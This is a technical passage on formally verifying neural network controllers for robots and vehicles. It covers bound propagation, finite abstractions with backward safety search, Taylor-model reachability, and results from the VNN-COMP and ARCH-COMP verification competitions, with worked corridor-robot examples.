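Sun and colleagues point out that it is *NP-hard* to decide whether some input in a given set makes a ReLU network's output satisfy a given condition. The problem belongs to the class called NP because, given the right phase pattern, one linear program can confirm that such an input exists. NP-hard means that it is also at least as hard as every other problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe that no method can solve every problem in NP in polynomial time, which is time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.

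This is because neurons can compute logic. If $x$, $y$ and $z$ are each 0 or 1, then $1 - \max(0,\ 1 - x - y - z)$ is 1 when at least one of them is 1, and 0 otherwise. A network built from such pieces can evaluate a long logical formula, so checking whether its output can reach a certain value amounts to checking whether the formula can be true. The condition on the output can also exclude inputs between 0 and 1, because $x - \max(0,\ 2x-1)$ is zero only at 0 and 1.

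NP-hardness describes the worst cases as networks grow, and a particular network may be easy. The logical formula needs one free input for every variable, but a robot with a perfect scanner and a fixed heading has only two, its coordinates, however many rays it has. With two free inputs and a fixed number of layers, the number of possible patterns grows only polynomially with the width, although each extra layer raises the exponent. If every ray had its own measurement error, the readings would vary independently and this advantage would be lost. NP-hardness therefore does not explain why 62 neurons took three and a half hours, which depended on the method and on this network.

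### Straight lines instead of cases

*Bound propagation* encloses each neuron's output between two straight lines and carries these lines through the network, without resolving undecided phases. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026) explain the method for control engineers in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*. Their tool, α,β-CROWN, applies it to any function built from a long list of standard operations.

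Suppose we know that a neuron's weighted sum $t$ lies between $\ell$ and $m$. If $\ell \ge 0$, the neuron is always active and $h = t$ exactly. If $m \le 0$, it always outputs zero. Only if the range extends to both sides of zero do we need two different lines:

$$\alpha t \ \le\ h\ \le\ \frac{m}{m-\ell}\,(t-\ell), \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1.$$

The upper line connects the two ends of the neuron's bent graph. The lower line passes through the bend, and we can choose its slope $\alpha$.

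In the corridor, neuron 1 is always active, so $h_1 = r-7$. For neuron 2, $t = 9-r$ lies between −1 and 1, which gives $\alpha(9-r) \le h_2 \le 5 - r/2$. Adding the two neurons gives

$$r - 7 + \alpha(9-r)\ \le\ u\ \le\ \tfrac{1}{2}r - 2.$$

The upper bound is largest at 10 m, where it equals the true maximum of 3. With $\alpha = 0$, the lower bound falls to 1 at 8 m, below the true minimum of 2. With $\alpha = 1$, the lower bound is 2 everywhere. The tool searches for good slopes by gradient ascent, which repeatedly adjusts them in the direction that improves the bound.

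Tracking only the range of each neuron would give a looser bound. Here $h_1$ lies between 1 and 3 and $h_2$ between 0 and 1, so these ranges allow their sum to be anything from 1 to 4. But $h_1$ is largest at 10 m and $h_2$ at 8 m, so the sum never reaches 4. The lines avoid this error because they include how both neurons depend on $r$.

In a deeper network, the tool works backward from the output. It replaces each neuron in the last hidden layer with one of its two lines. For an upper bound on the output, it uses the upper line where the neuron has a positive weight and the lower line where the weight is negative. It then substitutes the weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs and repeats until only the network's input is left. Li and colleagues say this takes about as long as computing a gradient.

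If the bounds are too loose to prove the property, the tool splits the input set and tries again on each part, a procedure called *branch and bound*. Suppose we want to prove that the robot always drives at least 1.5 m, but $\alpha$ is fixed at 0, which guarantees only 1 m. Splitting the range at 9 m proves the property, because neuron 2 is always active in one half and always inactive in the other, and both halves give a minimum of exactly 2 m. A graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of parts at once, but there may still be too many to check in the time available, in which case the tool reports an inconclusive result.

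Modern verifiers combine case splits with bounds. Wu and colleagues have Marabou recompute the bounds each time it tries a new set of phases, because any neuron that the bounds show to be always active or always inactive needs no further case split.

Bounds also work for smooth neurons such as tanh, which have no phases to enumerate. Entesari and Fazlyab (2026), in *Hierarchical End-to-End Taylor Bounds for Complete Neural Network Verification*, note that smooth networks, unlike those with affine pieces, have no exact mixed-integer formulation in general. But straight lines can still bound a smooth curve from above and below, and splitting the input range brings those lines closer together.

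### From competition networks to closed loops

Every year, developers test their verifiers against each other in the VNN-COMP competition. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report on seven ranked tools and 25 benchmarks. α,β-CROWN came first, followed by NeuralSAT, which searches over phases similarly to Marabou. Tools earned 10 points for a correct answer and lost 150 for a wrong one. Wooding (2026), in *VNN-COMP'26 Call for Participation*, announced a seventh round, with results due in Lisbon in July 2026.

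The 2025 benchmarks range from the small ACAS Xu aircraft networks to one named vggnet16, after an image classifier with about 138 million parameters. That is far larger than the 702-neuron network of Sun and colleagues, but the difficulty of verification also depends heavily on the size of the input set. A typical competition problem is to check whether a classifier's answer stays the same when the pixels of one particular image change slightly. Many neurons never change phase over such a small input set. Our corridor network, for example, has only one pattern if the robot is known to be between 8 and 8.5 m from the wall. For larger networks, one of the tools, NNV, also uses a method based on sampled data, which gives only probabilistic guarantees.

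VNN-COMP also tests a single pass through the network. A separate competition covers closed loops, and its controllers are much smaller. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes a cruise controller with five layers of 20 neurons each and a controller for a simple car model with one hidden layer of 500 neurons. The cruise controller takes in five numbers, while a LiDAR controller may take in hundreds.

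One reason for the smaller networks is that the loop runs the same network repeatedly. The cruise controller gives a command every 0.1 seconds and the safety property covers 5 seconds, so the network runs 50 times. Combining all 50 passes into one function of the starting state would produce a network with 250 layers and 5,000 neurons, with the car's motion between passes. The results of Sun and colleagues show that even a third layer can greatly increase the computation needed for exact enumeration.

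Tools therefore usually analyze one tick at a time, but then they can lose the connection between the state and the command, like the crude tool that raised a false alarm in the first corridor example. This can happen even with a perfect network verifier, which would report that $u$ lies between 2 and 3 m. Combining that range with distances from 8 to 10 m puts the robot 5 to 8 m from the wall after one tick, while the true range is 6 to 7 m.

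The better way is to bound the next state directly. Since $r' = r - h_1 - h_2 = 7 - h_2$, the two lines for neuron 2 give

$$2 + \tfrac{1}{2}r\ \le\ r'\ \le\ 7 - \alpha(9-r).$$

With $\alpha = 0$, this range is exactly 6 to 7 m. With $\alpha = 1$, the best slope for bounding the command from below, the upper limit would be 8 m. So the best bounds on the network alone are not necessarily the best for the loop.

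Li and colleagues follow this approach and treat the network and the equations of motion as one function. Their tool supports division, cosine and minimum, which the ray formulas for a turning vehicle use. CROWN-Reach, a related tool in the closed-loop competition, combines the lines for the network with Taylor models (polynomials with an error interval) for the vehicle.

The starting sets in the closed-loop competition are also small. The simple car starts in a square with sides of 0.05, and its heading and speed each vary over a range of 0.01. If these numbers are in metres and radians, covering a 10 m by 10 m room at every heading would take about 25 million such sets for one narrow range of speeds.

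## How is the set of safe starting states computed?

Sun and colleagues divide the state space into finitely many cells and draw an arrow from one cell to another wherever the robot might make that move in one tick. This graph is called a *finite abstraction* of the closed loop. They then look for the cells from which no path of arrows leads to an obstacle. This avoids covering a room with 25 million small starting sets and checking them one by one, which would repeat a lot of work because trajectories from different sets pass through the same states.

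### Cells and arrows

A cell combines one imaging-adapted region of the floor with a range for every other state variable. If the state has $n$ variables, the first two are the position, and the algorithm cuts the ranges of the remaining $n-2$ into intervals of length $\varepsilon$. With $r$ regions and ranges of lengths $L_3, \dots, L_n$, the number of cells is

$$N = r \cdot \frac{L_3}{\varepsilon} \cdots \frac{L_n}{\varepsilon}.$$

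For example, if a drone's velocity along each of two axes ranges from −1 to 1 m/s, dividing each range into intervals of $\varepsilon = 0.2$ m/s gives 10 × 10 = 100 velocity boxes for every region.

The algorithm starts with an arrow from every cell to every cell, then removes those that the feasibility check from the previous section rules out. This is safe because an arrow stays in place if its check runs out of time, so a timeout can leave an extra arrow but can't cause one to be missing.

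Most pairs of cells are too far apart for the robot to get from one to the other in one tick, so the algorithm groups the cells into coarse cells, using the coarser partition from the primary lasers. It first checks whether the robot can get from a given cell into a coarse cell. If not, it removes all the arrows from the given cell into that coarse cell at once. Otherwise, it checks the cells inside the coarse cell one at a time.

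### Backward from the obstacle

Suppose there are six cells, F is an obstacle, and the checks have left these arrows:

- A → A and A → B
- B → A
- C → B and C → D
- D → E
- E → F

The unsafe set $U_0$ initially consists of all cells that contain a point of an obstacle or of the outer wall. In each round, the algorithm adds the *predecessors*, meaning every cell with an arrow into the set:

$$U_k = U_{k-1} \cup \mathrm{Pre}(U_{k-1}).$$

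| Round | Unsafe set | Why it changes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | F | F is the obstacle |
| 1 | E, F | E → F |
| 2 | D, E, F | D → E |
| 3 | C, D, E, F | C → D |
| 4 | C, D, E, F | no change, since A and B only lead to A and B |

The algorithm stops when a round adds no cells, which is called reaching a *fixed point*. It always stops, because every earlier round adds at least one cell and the number of cells is finite. The remaining cells, A and B, form the safe initial-state set.

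### Why the returned states are safe

The graph is only useful if it contains every move the robot can make. To state this precisely, Sun and colleagues use a *simulation relation*. Their relation pairs each state with the cell that contains it, and it has to meet two conditions:

1. Every state belongs to some cell.
2. If $x$ belongs to cell $s$ and the robot moves from $x$ to $x'$ in one tick, there is an arrow from $s$ to a cell that contains $x'$.

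Every trajectory of the robot then follows a path in the graph, although the graph may also contain paths that no robot takes.

Suppose the robot starts in a cell $s_0$ that the algorithm returned as safe. By the second condition, an arrow leads from $s_0$ to a cell $s_1$ that contains the next state. If $s_1$ were unsafe, $s_0$ would be a predecessor of an unsafe cell, and the algorithm would have added it to the unsafe set before stopping. So $s_1$ is safe. By the same argument, the next state after $s_1$ is in a safe cell $s_2$, and so on for every later tick. Every cell that contains a point of an obstacle was in $U_0$, so no safe cell contains one, and the robot is outside the obstacles at every tick.

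This proof covers any length of time. It remains valid however many superfluous arrows the graph has, but a single missing arrow can invalidate it. If a rounding error made the solver rule out the arrow from D to E, the algorithm would return A, B, C and D as safe, and every robot that started in D would be in the obstacle two ticks later. Sun and colleagues derive the simulation relation from the correctness of their solver, so the unanalysed rounding errors mentioned earlier affect the theorem directly.

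The published algorithm can also miss arrows because it limits every state variable to a fixed range and has no cell for states outside that range. Suppose the cells cover speeds up to 1 m/s and the network accelerates the robot to 1.2 m/s. The new state belongs to no cell, so no arrow records the move. If this happens from every state in a cell, the cell has no outgoing arrows, and the algorithm counts it as safe.

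The same thing happens if the robot jumps across the outer wall within one tick. In the 2019 version, Sun and colleagues redefined a safe trajectory to require that the robot also stay inside the workspace, but they did not add a cell for the outside. So the theorem holds only if the robot never leaves the modelled range. An easy fix is to add one cell for everything outside and have the algorithm treat it as an obstacle.

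### Safe states that the graph loses

Cell C in the example has one arrow to the safe cell B and one to the unsafe cell D. Suppose C is 1 m wide, and robots that start in its left 60 cm drive to B while the others drive to D. The algorithm discards all of C, although more than half of it is safe.

Cutting C down the middle recovers the left half, which has an arrow only to B. The right half still has arrows to both B and D, because its first 10 cm lead to B and the rest to D. If we keep halving whichever piece has both arrows, then after five cuts in total we have recovered 59.4 of the 60 cm that lead to B. Cutting C into a front and a back half would recover nothing, because each half would keep both arrows.

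The computed set can also leave out safe states because the graph joins moves that belong to different robots. Suppose D had a second arrow, to A, and every robot arriving from C landed in the part of D that leads to A. These robots would be safe, but the graph would still contain the path C → D → E → F. Only smaller cells can remove this path, and better solvers can't, because each arrow in it is a move that some robot can make.

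Cell size can determine whether the algorithm returns anything. If the corridor robot with the prompt motor has a radius of 0.5 m, it collides when its centre is less than 0.5 m from the wall. When its distance $d$ from the wall is more than 2 m, it moves to $d/2 + 1$, and at 2 m or less it stays put. All starting distances of at least 0.5 m are therefore safe.

With cells 4 m wide, the first cell runs from 0 to 4 m and is unsafe because it contains collisions. Robots that start 4 to 8 m away end up 3 to 5 m away, which is partly inside the first cell, so the second cell is unsafe too. Robots from the third cell move into the second, and the same reasoning rules out every other cell in the corridor. With cells 2 m wide, robots from the second cell (2 to 4 m) stay within 2 to 3 m, and the algorithm returns all starting distances of 2 m or more as safe.

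The parameter $\varepsilon$ can't make the cells smaller on the floor, because it only controls how finely the other variables are divided. An open area with few cuts may therefore remain one large region. A program could cut these regions further, since any part of an imaging-adapted region is also imaging-adapted, but the published algorithm has no step for finding cells worth splitting. This is one reason its safe set may not be the largest possible.

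Two details of the published algorithm make the losses worse than necessary. The regions include their edges, and touching a wall counts as a collision, so the definition of $U_0$, taken literally, includes every region that borders a wall. Treating the walls as separate cells would avoid this.

The second, more important detail is that the pseudocode skips the check for pairs of cells within the same coarse cell. The arrows between them always stay, so one unsafe cell makes its whole coarse cell unsafe. If B and C were in the same coarse cell, the arrow from B to C would remain, so B would become unsafe, then A, and no safe cells would be left.

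A coarse cell is defined to include every speed possible in its part of the floor, so a robot at rest would count as unsafe if a fast robot in the same coarse cell did. For a robot with momentum, this would probably make the entire room unsafe, because a fast enough robot in any coarse cell crosses into the next one or, in the outermost cells, hits the wall. Checking the skipped pairs as well would solve the problem, and the program that Sun and colleagues actually ran may do so.

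### What the theorem assumes

The theorem requires linear equations of motion, in addition to the observation model's assumptions of a fixed heading, an exact map and a perfect scanner. Sun and colleagues point out that some nonlinear vehicles can meet the linearity requirement, because a change of variables and commands makes their motion linear. A simple car model is one example, but a scanner bolted to a car turns with it, so the heading is still not fixed.

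The theorem also treats the robot as a point and checks its position only at whole ticks. At 1 m/s and ten ticks per second, the robot moves 10 cm per tick, so it could pass through a 5 cm thick panel between two ticks. Enlarging the obstacles would solve both problems. For a round robot 40 cm wide, they would have to grow by 20 cm to account for its body, plus 5 cm because the robot is never more than 5 cm from a checked position. The program would then need two maps, one with the enlarged obstacles for checking collisions and one with the real obstacles for computing the scanner's readings.

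### How long would a whole room take?

Neither version of the study reports a finished safe set. The four results tables cover the partition of the floor, the pre-processing for various networks, the pre-processing for various regions, and the check of a single transition. The method is sound under its assumptions, but we don't know what share of a room it can certify. The tables allow a rough estimate of the computing time.

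The smallest job with 12 vertices has 8 lasers and 137 regions. If the state is only the position, there are 137² = 18,769 ordered pairs of regions. One transition check took 2.6 seconds for the network with two layers of 40 neurons, so checking every pair would take about 14 hours. This is in addition to the almost five hours of pre-processing estimated earlier. With the drone's 100 velocity boxes per region, there would be 13,700 cells and 188 million pairs, and the checks would take over 15 years.

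298 lasers produce 142,487 regions, which gives 20 billion pairs to check. Checking them all would take 68 years at 0.1 seconds per pair, the fastest time in the table, even without any velocities.

The coarse cells should reduce this a lot, but Sun and colleagues do not report by how much. Suppose the robot can reach parts of four coarse cells from any given cell, and each coarse cell contains the same number of cells. The number of checks is then lowest with about 755 coarse cells of 189 cells each. Every cell would need 755 coarse checks and about as many fine ones, for a total of roughly 1,500 instead of 142,487. The 68 years would shrink to about nine months on one processor, and many processors could share the work because the checks are independent.

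The algorithm's loops run over pairs of cells, so for a given number of velocity boxes, the number of checks grows at most with the square of the number of regions. Sun and colleagues write instead that the number of network analyses is exponential in the number of regions. The number of cells does grow exponentially with the number of state variables, as the formula for $N$ shows. With ten intervals per variable, each extra variable multiplies the number of cells by 10 and the number of pairs by 100.

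One can analyse the network once per cell, rather than once per pair of cells, by enclosing all the next states from a cell in a single set, for instance with bound propagation. The cell then gets an arrow to every cell that this set overlaps. The set may overlap cells that the robot can't reach, but the extra arrows don't affect soundness.

### Training a controller that stays safe

Two of the three researchers, Sun and Shoukry, later built their graph this way to train a network rather than to check a finished one. In *Provably Correct Training of Neural Network Controllers Using Reachability Analysis* (2021), they work out which controllers would be safe in each cell and then train a network constrained to be one of them.

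Sun and Shoukry's ReLU networks take the state $x$ directly and compute $u = Kx + b$ on each affine piece, for some matrix $K$ and vector $b$. They limit $K$ and $b$ to a bounded set and divide this set into boxes. For every cell and every box, they over-approximate the set of states that the vehicle can reach from the cell in one tick with any controller from the box. They label each arrow in the graph with the boxes that can produce it.

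The backward computation also changes, because the designer can now choose the controller. A cell becomes unsafe only if every box has an arrow from it into the unsafe set. In our example, suppose one box of controllers takes all robots in C to B, while another takes some of them to D. The original algorithm would discard C if the finished network behaved like the second box. The new algorithm keeps C and records that only the first box is allowed there.

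Sun and Shoukry then train a small network for each safe cell. Ordinary training may push $K$ and $b$ out of the allowed box, so they correct the network's last layer with a linear program. The program brings every affine piece that overlaps the cell back into the box while minimizing a bound on the resulting change in the commands. The hidden layers stay the same, so the pieces do not move. Finally, they join the small networks into one large network with a fixed component that detects which cell the state is in and switches on the network for that cell.

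The finished controller is safe for all future ticks, by the same argument as before. The correction doesn't guarantee that the vehicle reaches its goal, which depends on good training and must be checked separately.

This time there are results for complete runs. The tests used a simulated wheeled robot that steers while driving at constant speed, with its heading as a third state variable. The table shows results for two floor plans, each with a coarser and a finer grid and 160 controller boxes.

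| Floor plan | Cells | Cells both safe and able to reach the goal | Computing next states (s) | Building the graph (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 552 | 400 | 52.6 | 82.3 |
| 1 | 1,104 | 800 | 108.2 | 333.0 |
| 2 | 904 | 632 | 88.1 | 159.1 |
| 2 | 1,808 | 1,264 | 202.1 | 634.6 |

For the coarser grid on the first floor plan, the whole procedure took about 16 minutes, including training and the collection of training data. The backward computation took 0.06 seconds of that. Finding the arrows takes up almost all of the verification time.

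Doubling the number of cells left the certified share unchanged, at 72 per cent on the first floor plan and 70 per cent on the second. The extra cuts may have been useless, like the one between the front and back of C, or the uncertified cells may contain few states from which any allowed controller could keep the vehicle safe.

The time needed to compute the next states grows linearly with the number of cells, but the time needed to build the graph quadruples when the number of cells doubles. Sun and Shoukry write that the computing time grows linearly, which is right only for the next states. One would expect quadratic growth for the graph if the program compares each set of next states with every cell. These comparisons are simple geometry and take far less computation than a network analysis for every pair.

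In a separate test, they increased the number of state variables from 2 to 10. The number of cells rose from 69 to 17,664, and the time to build the graph rose from 0.7 seconds to 2.7 hours. The number of cells only doubled with each added variable, so each added variable apparently had just two intervals, which is very coarse for a speed or an angle.

Sun and Shoukry also trained three ordinary networks on the same data without the safety correction. For each network, they found starting states that led to a collision, and the corrected controller avoided collisions from the same states. They then put a controller on a small physical car called PiCar. To allow for differences between the car and its model, they added a bounded disturbance when computing the next states. The car drove several laps of a small track without a collision.

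This work removes several limits of the earlier theorem. It allows nonlinear equations of motion, turning, and some error in the vehicle model, and it presents finished safe sets. But the networks receive the true state, measured by a motion capture system outside the PiCar, instead of LiDAR scans. The obstacle positions must still be known, and the proof still covers only whole ticks.

Putting the scanner back would require adding the ray formulas and extending the proof to cover cases where the robot misidentifies its cell. The controller switches between its small networks according to the robot's cell, and a robot with only a scanner would have to work out its cell from the scan. Two places in a building, such as identical rooms, can produce the same scan, so the robot could pick the wrong cell. The method also does not address the original question, which was how to verify a network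 that somebody else has already trained.

*Abstraction-based* design can also use a neural network that comes with no guarantees. *NNSynth* (2021), a tool for systems with random disturbances, first trains such a network and evaluates it only at the centre of each cell. It then builds a finite abstraction from the resulting commands and derives the final controller from this abstraction. The abstraction contains one command per cell instead of every possible command, so there are fewer to consider.

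Sun and Shoukry (2022), in *Neurosymbolic Motion and Task Planning for Linear Temporal Logic Tasks*, address a separate obstacle, the need to know the map during training. They train a library of networks before the workspace or the task is known. Once both are known, their method selects suitable networks and combines them into one planner with a correctness guarantee. The robot can thus work in a room that was not part of its training, but the guarantee applies only once the planner has a description of that room.

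## How are the vehicle's possible states followed forward in time?

The backward search needs a graph of the whole state space. Verifiers of nonlinear vehicles more often work forward from one starting set, tick by tick, up to a chosen time horizon. A car is nonlinear because its change of position depends on its speed times the cosine of its heading. No algorithm can compute exact reachable sets for nonlinear systems in general (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2023, *POLAR-Express*), so verifiers over-approximate them. The difficulty is that each tick's error becomes part of the next tick's starting set.

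### The link between state and command

Suppose $x$ is a robot's distance in metres from the centre line of a corridor, with walls at −2 and 2. In each tick the network steers the robot halfway back to the centre:

$$x' = x + u, \qquad u = -0.5x.$$

The robot starts somewhere in $[-1, 1]$. A tool that keeps separate intervals for the state and the command loses the link between them. It computes that the command $u$ lies in $[-0.5, 0.5]$ and adds the two intervals to get $[-1.5, 1.5]$, but the true set is $[-0.5, 0.5]$.

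The computed interval grows by half at every tick. After two ticks it is $[-2.25, 2.25]$, which includes both walls, so the proof fails. After ten ticks it extends almost 58 m to either side, while every real robot is within a millimetre of the centre line.

Writing both quantities as functions of the starting position $x_0$ fixes this. Then $u = -0.5x_0$ and $x' = x_0 - 0.5x_0 = 0.5x_0$, which gives the true set.

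### Polynomials with an error interval

Most networks are not this simple, so the state after a few ticks has no short exact formula. A *Taylor model* replaces the formula with a polynomial $p$ and an interval $I$, called the remainder, such that

$$f(x_0) \in p(x_0) + I \quad \text{for every } x_0 \text{ in the starting set.}$$

The polynomial keeps the link to the starting state, and the remainder covers whatever the polynomial gets wrong.

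Let the corridor robot's network be a single smooth neuron, $u = -\tanh(x/2)$. For $x_0$ in $[-1, 1]$, the first terms of the Taylor series give $\tanh(x_0/2) = x_0/2 - x_0^3/24$ with an error of at most 0.0038. The position after one tick is therefore

$$x_1 \in \frac{x_0}{2} + \frac{x_0^3}{24} + [-0.0038,\ 0.0038].$$

This places the robot within 0.546 m of the centre line. The true limit is 0.538 m, and separate intervals would give 1.462 m.

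In the second tick, the new command contains the term $-x_1/2$, so it contains half of the old error with the opposite sign. The two errors partly cancel in reality, but the remainder is only an interval, with no record of which starting state has which error, so the tool has to add their bounds, 0.0038 and 0.0019. The tool also drops all powers of $x_0$ above the third to keep the polynomial short, and adds a bound on them to the remainder, along with the error of a new approximation of tanh. The remainder grows to about ±0.0075. The resulting limit of 0.284 m is still close to the true 0.275 m, whereas separate intervals give 2.09 m and a false alarm.

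So the Taylor model has the same weakness as the separate intervals, but only in its small remainder. In this example, the remainder carried over from earlier ticks grows by half at every tick, as the whole interval did. Without further measures, the 4 mm from the first tick alone would grow to more than 2 m after about 16 more ticks.

### A network as a differential equation

Taylor models are older than neural network verification. Flow\*, a tool for *hybrid systems*, uses them to enclose the solutions of differential equations. A hybrid system has finitely many modes, each with its own set of differential equations, and can jump between them. One example is a car that brakes when it gets within a certain distance of a wall.

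Ivanov, Weimer and colleagues (2018), in *Verisig*, found a way to give Flow\* the network as well. For a neuron with weighted sum $z$, they introduce an artificial time $t$ and define $g(t) = \tanh(tz)$. By the chain rule,

$$g'(t) = z\,(1 - g(t)^2), \qquad g(0) = 0, \qquad g(1) = \tanh(z).$$

Solving this equation from $t = 0$ to $t = 1$ therefore computes the neuron's output. For $z = 0.5$, $g$ starts at 0 with slope 0.5 and reaches 0.462, which is $\tanh(0.5)$. The sigmoid, another smooth activation function, has a similar equation.

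Each layer becomes one mode, in which all its neurons evolve together over this artificial second. The system then jumps to the next mode, where it computes the next layer's weighted sums and resets the clock. After the last layer, the system has the control command, and the vehicle's equations of motion run for one time step. The network and vehicle together form a single hybrid system. The translation is exact, so any over-approximation comes from Flow\*.

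Ivanov and colleagues compared Verisig's running time with that of a mixed-integer solver that approximated each neuron with a piecewise linear function. The solver was faster for small or shallow networks, but its running time grew exponentially with the number of layers. Verisig's grew linearly because Flow\* repeats the same kind of computation for every layer. Verisig doesn't work for ReLU networks, because a ReLU neuron has a kink and is not the solution of the kind of differential equation Verisig uses to represent neurons.

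### Taylor models straight through the network

Solving a differential equation is an indirect way to handle a function as well known as tanh. According to Wang and colleagues, newer tools such as Verisig 2.0 and their own POLAR-Express instead pass Taylor models through the network layer by layer. These tools replace each neuron with a polynomial and an error interval, as we did by hand for the corridor robot. Verisig 2.0 still requires differentiable neurons. The subtitle of its paper mentions *Taylor model preconditioning*, which means choosing coordinates in which the error box fits more tightly.

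POLAR-Express accepts any continuous neuron, including ReLU. For a weighted sum $t$ between $a < 0$ and $b > 0$, it uses a *Bernstein polynomial*, a smooth curve built from the function's values at evenly spaced points. For ReLU this curve $p$ never lies below the function, and the gap is widest at the kink, where it equals $p(0)$. Moving the curve down by half that gap gives

$$\max(0, t) \in p(t) - \tfrac{1}{2}p(0) + \left[-\tfrac{1}{2}p(0),\ \tfrac{1}{2}p(0)\right].$$

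On $[-1, 1]$, the straight line $p(t) = (t+1)/2$ has a remainder of ±0.25, and the parabola $p(t) = (t+1)^2/4$ has a remainder of ±0.125. A fourth-order curve reduces it only to about ±0.094, so the improvement from raising the order soon becomes small. Wang and colleagues report that, on one benchmark, this construction gave tighter sets than their earlier tool POLAR and cut the running time from 7.1 to 1.8 seconds.

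POLAR-Express also reduces the growth of remainders inside the network. Each layer multiplies the error box by a matrix, which generally produces a tilted shape, and an upright box drawn around that shape includes extra space. For example, eight turns of 45 degrees return a square to its original position, but if a tool replaces the shape with an upright box after every turn, the box becomes √2 times wider each time and ends up 16 times as wide as the original square. POLAR-Express avoids much of this growth, called the *wrapping effect*, by storing the original box together with the product of the matrices and drawing a new box only when it needs one. Wang and colleagues call remainders stored this way *symbolic remainders*.

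In a comparison by its own developers, POLAR-Express was the fastest of seven tools and gave the tightest bounds. They classify only POLAR-Express and Verisig 2.0 as describing the reachable state as a function of the starting state, and the other five as mainly enclosing the range of reachable states.

One of these five is NNV, which uses *star sets*. A star is a centre $c$ plus a combination of fixed vectors $v_i$, whose coefficients have to satisfy linear inequalities:

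$$\{\,c + a_1v_1 + \dots + a_mv_m \;:\; Pa \le q\,\}.$$

A program can pass a star through an affine function by transforming only the centre and the vectors. At a ReLU neuron, it can split the star into two, one for each phase, without approximation. Tran and Xiang say that set operations are more efficient with stars than with general polytopes, which are shapes with flat faces. But the number of stars can still grow exponentially with the number of neurons, unless the tool encloses both phases in one larger star.

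Stars can keep the link between state and command too, if the system is linear. In the first corridor example, the starting set is $x = a$ with $-1 \le a \le 1$, and the command is $-0.5a$. Their sum, $0.5a$, is exact because both use the same $a$. But a turning car curves the set, and a star cannot represent a curved set exactly because its faces are flat. For nonlinear vehicles, NNV therefore relies on CORA, a separate reachability tool.

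### Cutting up the starting set

All these tools give tighter results for smaller starting sets. With separate intervals, a starting piece of width $w$ at the edge of $[-1, 1]$ leads to an outer limit of $0.5 + w/2$ after one tick.

| Pieces | Width of each | Outer limit after one tick |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 20 | 0.1 | 0.55 |

The true limit is 0.5. Each cut improves Taylor models far more. For a polynomial of order three, halving the width of a narrow set reduces the approximation error to about a sixteenth, because the error grows with the fourth power of the width.

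The safe initial-state set is then the union of all the pieces with a successful proof, since each proof covers every trajectory that starts in its piece. The combined proof holds up to the shortest time horizon among these pieces. A failed proof for one piece does not affect its neighbours, whereas in the finite abstraction one unsafe cell can make many others unsafe.

Ivanov and colleagues did this for Mountain Car, a standard exercise in which an underpowered car has to roll back up one hill to gain enough speed to climb another. The network had two hidden layers of 16 neurons. They checked performance rather than collisions, requiring the car to reach the top with a score of at least 90. They divided the starting positions from −0.6 to −0.4 into 13 pieces because the network behaves very differently at the two ends.

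Verisig proved the property for 12 pieces, which cover 95 per cent of the interval, in about three hours of computing time. The proof failed for the piece from −0.6 to −0.59, and a simulation started at −0.6 ended with a score of 88, which is a true counterexample. Other starting points in that piece may still satisfy the property, and one could divide the piece further to find them.

Their second test used a simulated quadrotor with six state variables. They divided a 10 cm square of starting positions into 16 smaller squares, and Verisig proved for each that the quadrotor never strays more than 32 cm from its planned route. This took seven and a half hours in total, even though the starting states varied in only two of the six variables.

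The number of pieces grows exponentially with the number of state variables, as does the number of cells in the finite abstraction. With ten intervals per variable, a car with two position coordinates, a heading and a speed needs 10,000 pieces, and a drone with 12 state variables needs a trillion. Tools therefore cut mainly along the variables that cause the most error, which slows this exponential growth but doesn't remove it. The racing-car study divides its starting set to keep the error small, and its rays cause further splits near corners.

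### When the horizon ends

A forward proof holds only up to its horizon, whereas the backward search covers all future ticks. Extending the horizon takes more computation, and the accumulated remainders can make the sets too large to prove anything.

A forward computation can give an unbounded guarantee if it shows that the vehicle always returns to the starting set. In the corridor, the Taylor model shows that every robot that starts within 1 m of the centre line is within 0.546 m of it one tick later. Every robot is then back inside the starting set, so the same proof applies to every later tick. A set that the vehicle never leaves is called an *invariant*. If the starting set consists of many pieces, the robots from each piece have to end up somewhere in the union of the certified pieces. Wang and colleagues note that invariants are still hard to compute for systems with many variables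 and general nonlinear motion, which is why most tools only cover a finite horizon.

Flow\* and similar forward tools also enclose the continuous motion during each tick, in segments called *flowpipes*, so they would detect a robot passing through a thin panel between ticks. This is an advantage over the theorem of Sun and colleagues, which does not cover motion between ticks.

### What the tools solved in 2026

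The closed-loop competition mentioned earlier is part of ARCH-COMP, a yearly comparison of verification tools. In the July 2026 report, Sasaki and colleagues describe how four tools, CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach, did on 12 benchmarks. All four ran on the same 64-core server. The table gives times in seconds for some of the harder and easier problems, with a dash where the report lists no result.

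| Benchmark | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise controller | 3.2 | 2.9 | 0.5 |
| Simple car model | 8.0 | 10.5 | 7.1 |
| Robot passing an obstacle, robust training | 2.3 | 22.5 | 7.6 |
| Robot passing an obstacle, ordinary training | 412 | 135 | not proved |
| Quadrotor with 12 state variables | 33 | 3,466 | not proved |
| Spacecraft docking | not proved | – | not proved |

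The fourth tool, immrax, proved the cruise controller safe in 0.12 seconds, but for a different model, in which the network updates its command continuously instead of once per tick. For a simple pendulum, this difference led immrax to find a run that violates the property, although the other three tools proved the controller correct.

The quadrotor shows how much the number of variables matters. Its starting set covers a range of values in six variables, and CROWN-Reach split that set into 1,024 pieces. JuliaReach could prove the property only after shrinking each of the six ranges to a hundredth of its length, which leaves a trillionth of the original volume. On a benchmark with a pole balanced on a cart, CORA proved the property only for ranges 40 per cent as long as required, which with four variables is less than 3 per cent of the required starting set.

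The robot that has to pass an obstacle is the example closest to our problem. It was tested with two controllers of the same size, an ordinary one trained on single states and a robust one trained on whole sets of states. CROWN-Reach needed 640 pieces for the ordinary network and 25 for the robust one, and CORA verified the robust one about 180 times faster. A designer who is free to retrain the network can therefore gain more by doing so than by switching tools.

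Even here the starting set is small, a square with sides of 0.2 in which the robot always starts at rest with the same heading. Covering a square room 50 times as long and wide would take 2,500 such sets. At the speed of CROWN-Reach on the ordinary network, processing them would take almost four days on the server, for a single heading and a horizon of 6 seconds.

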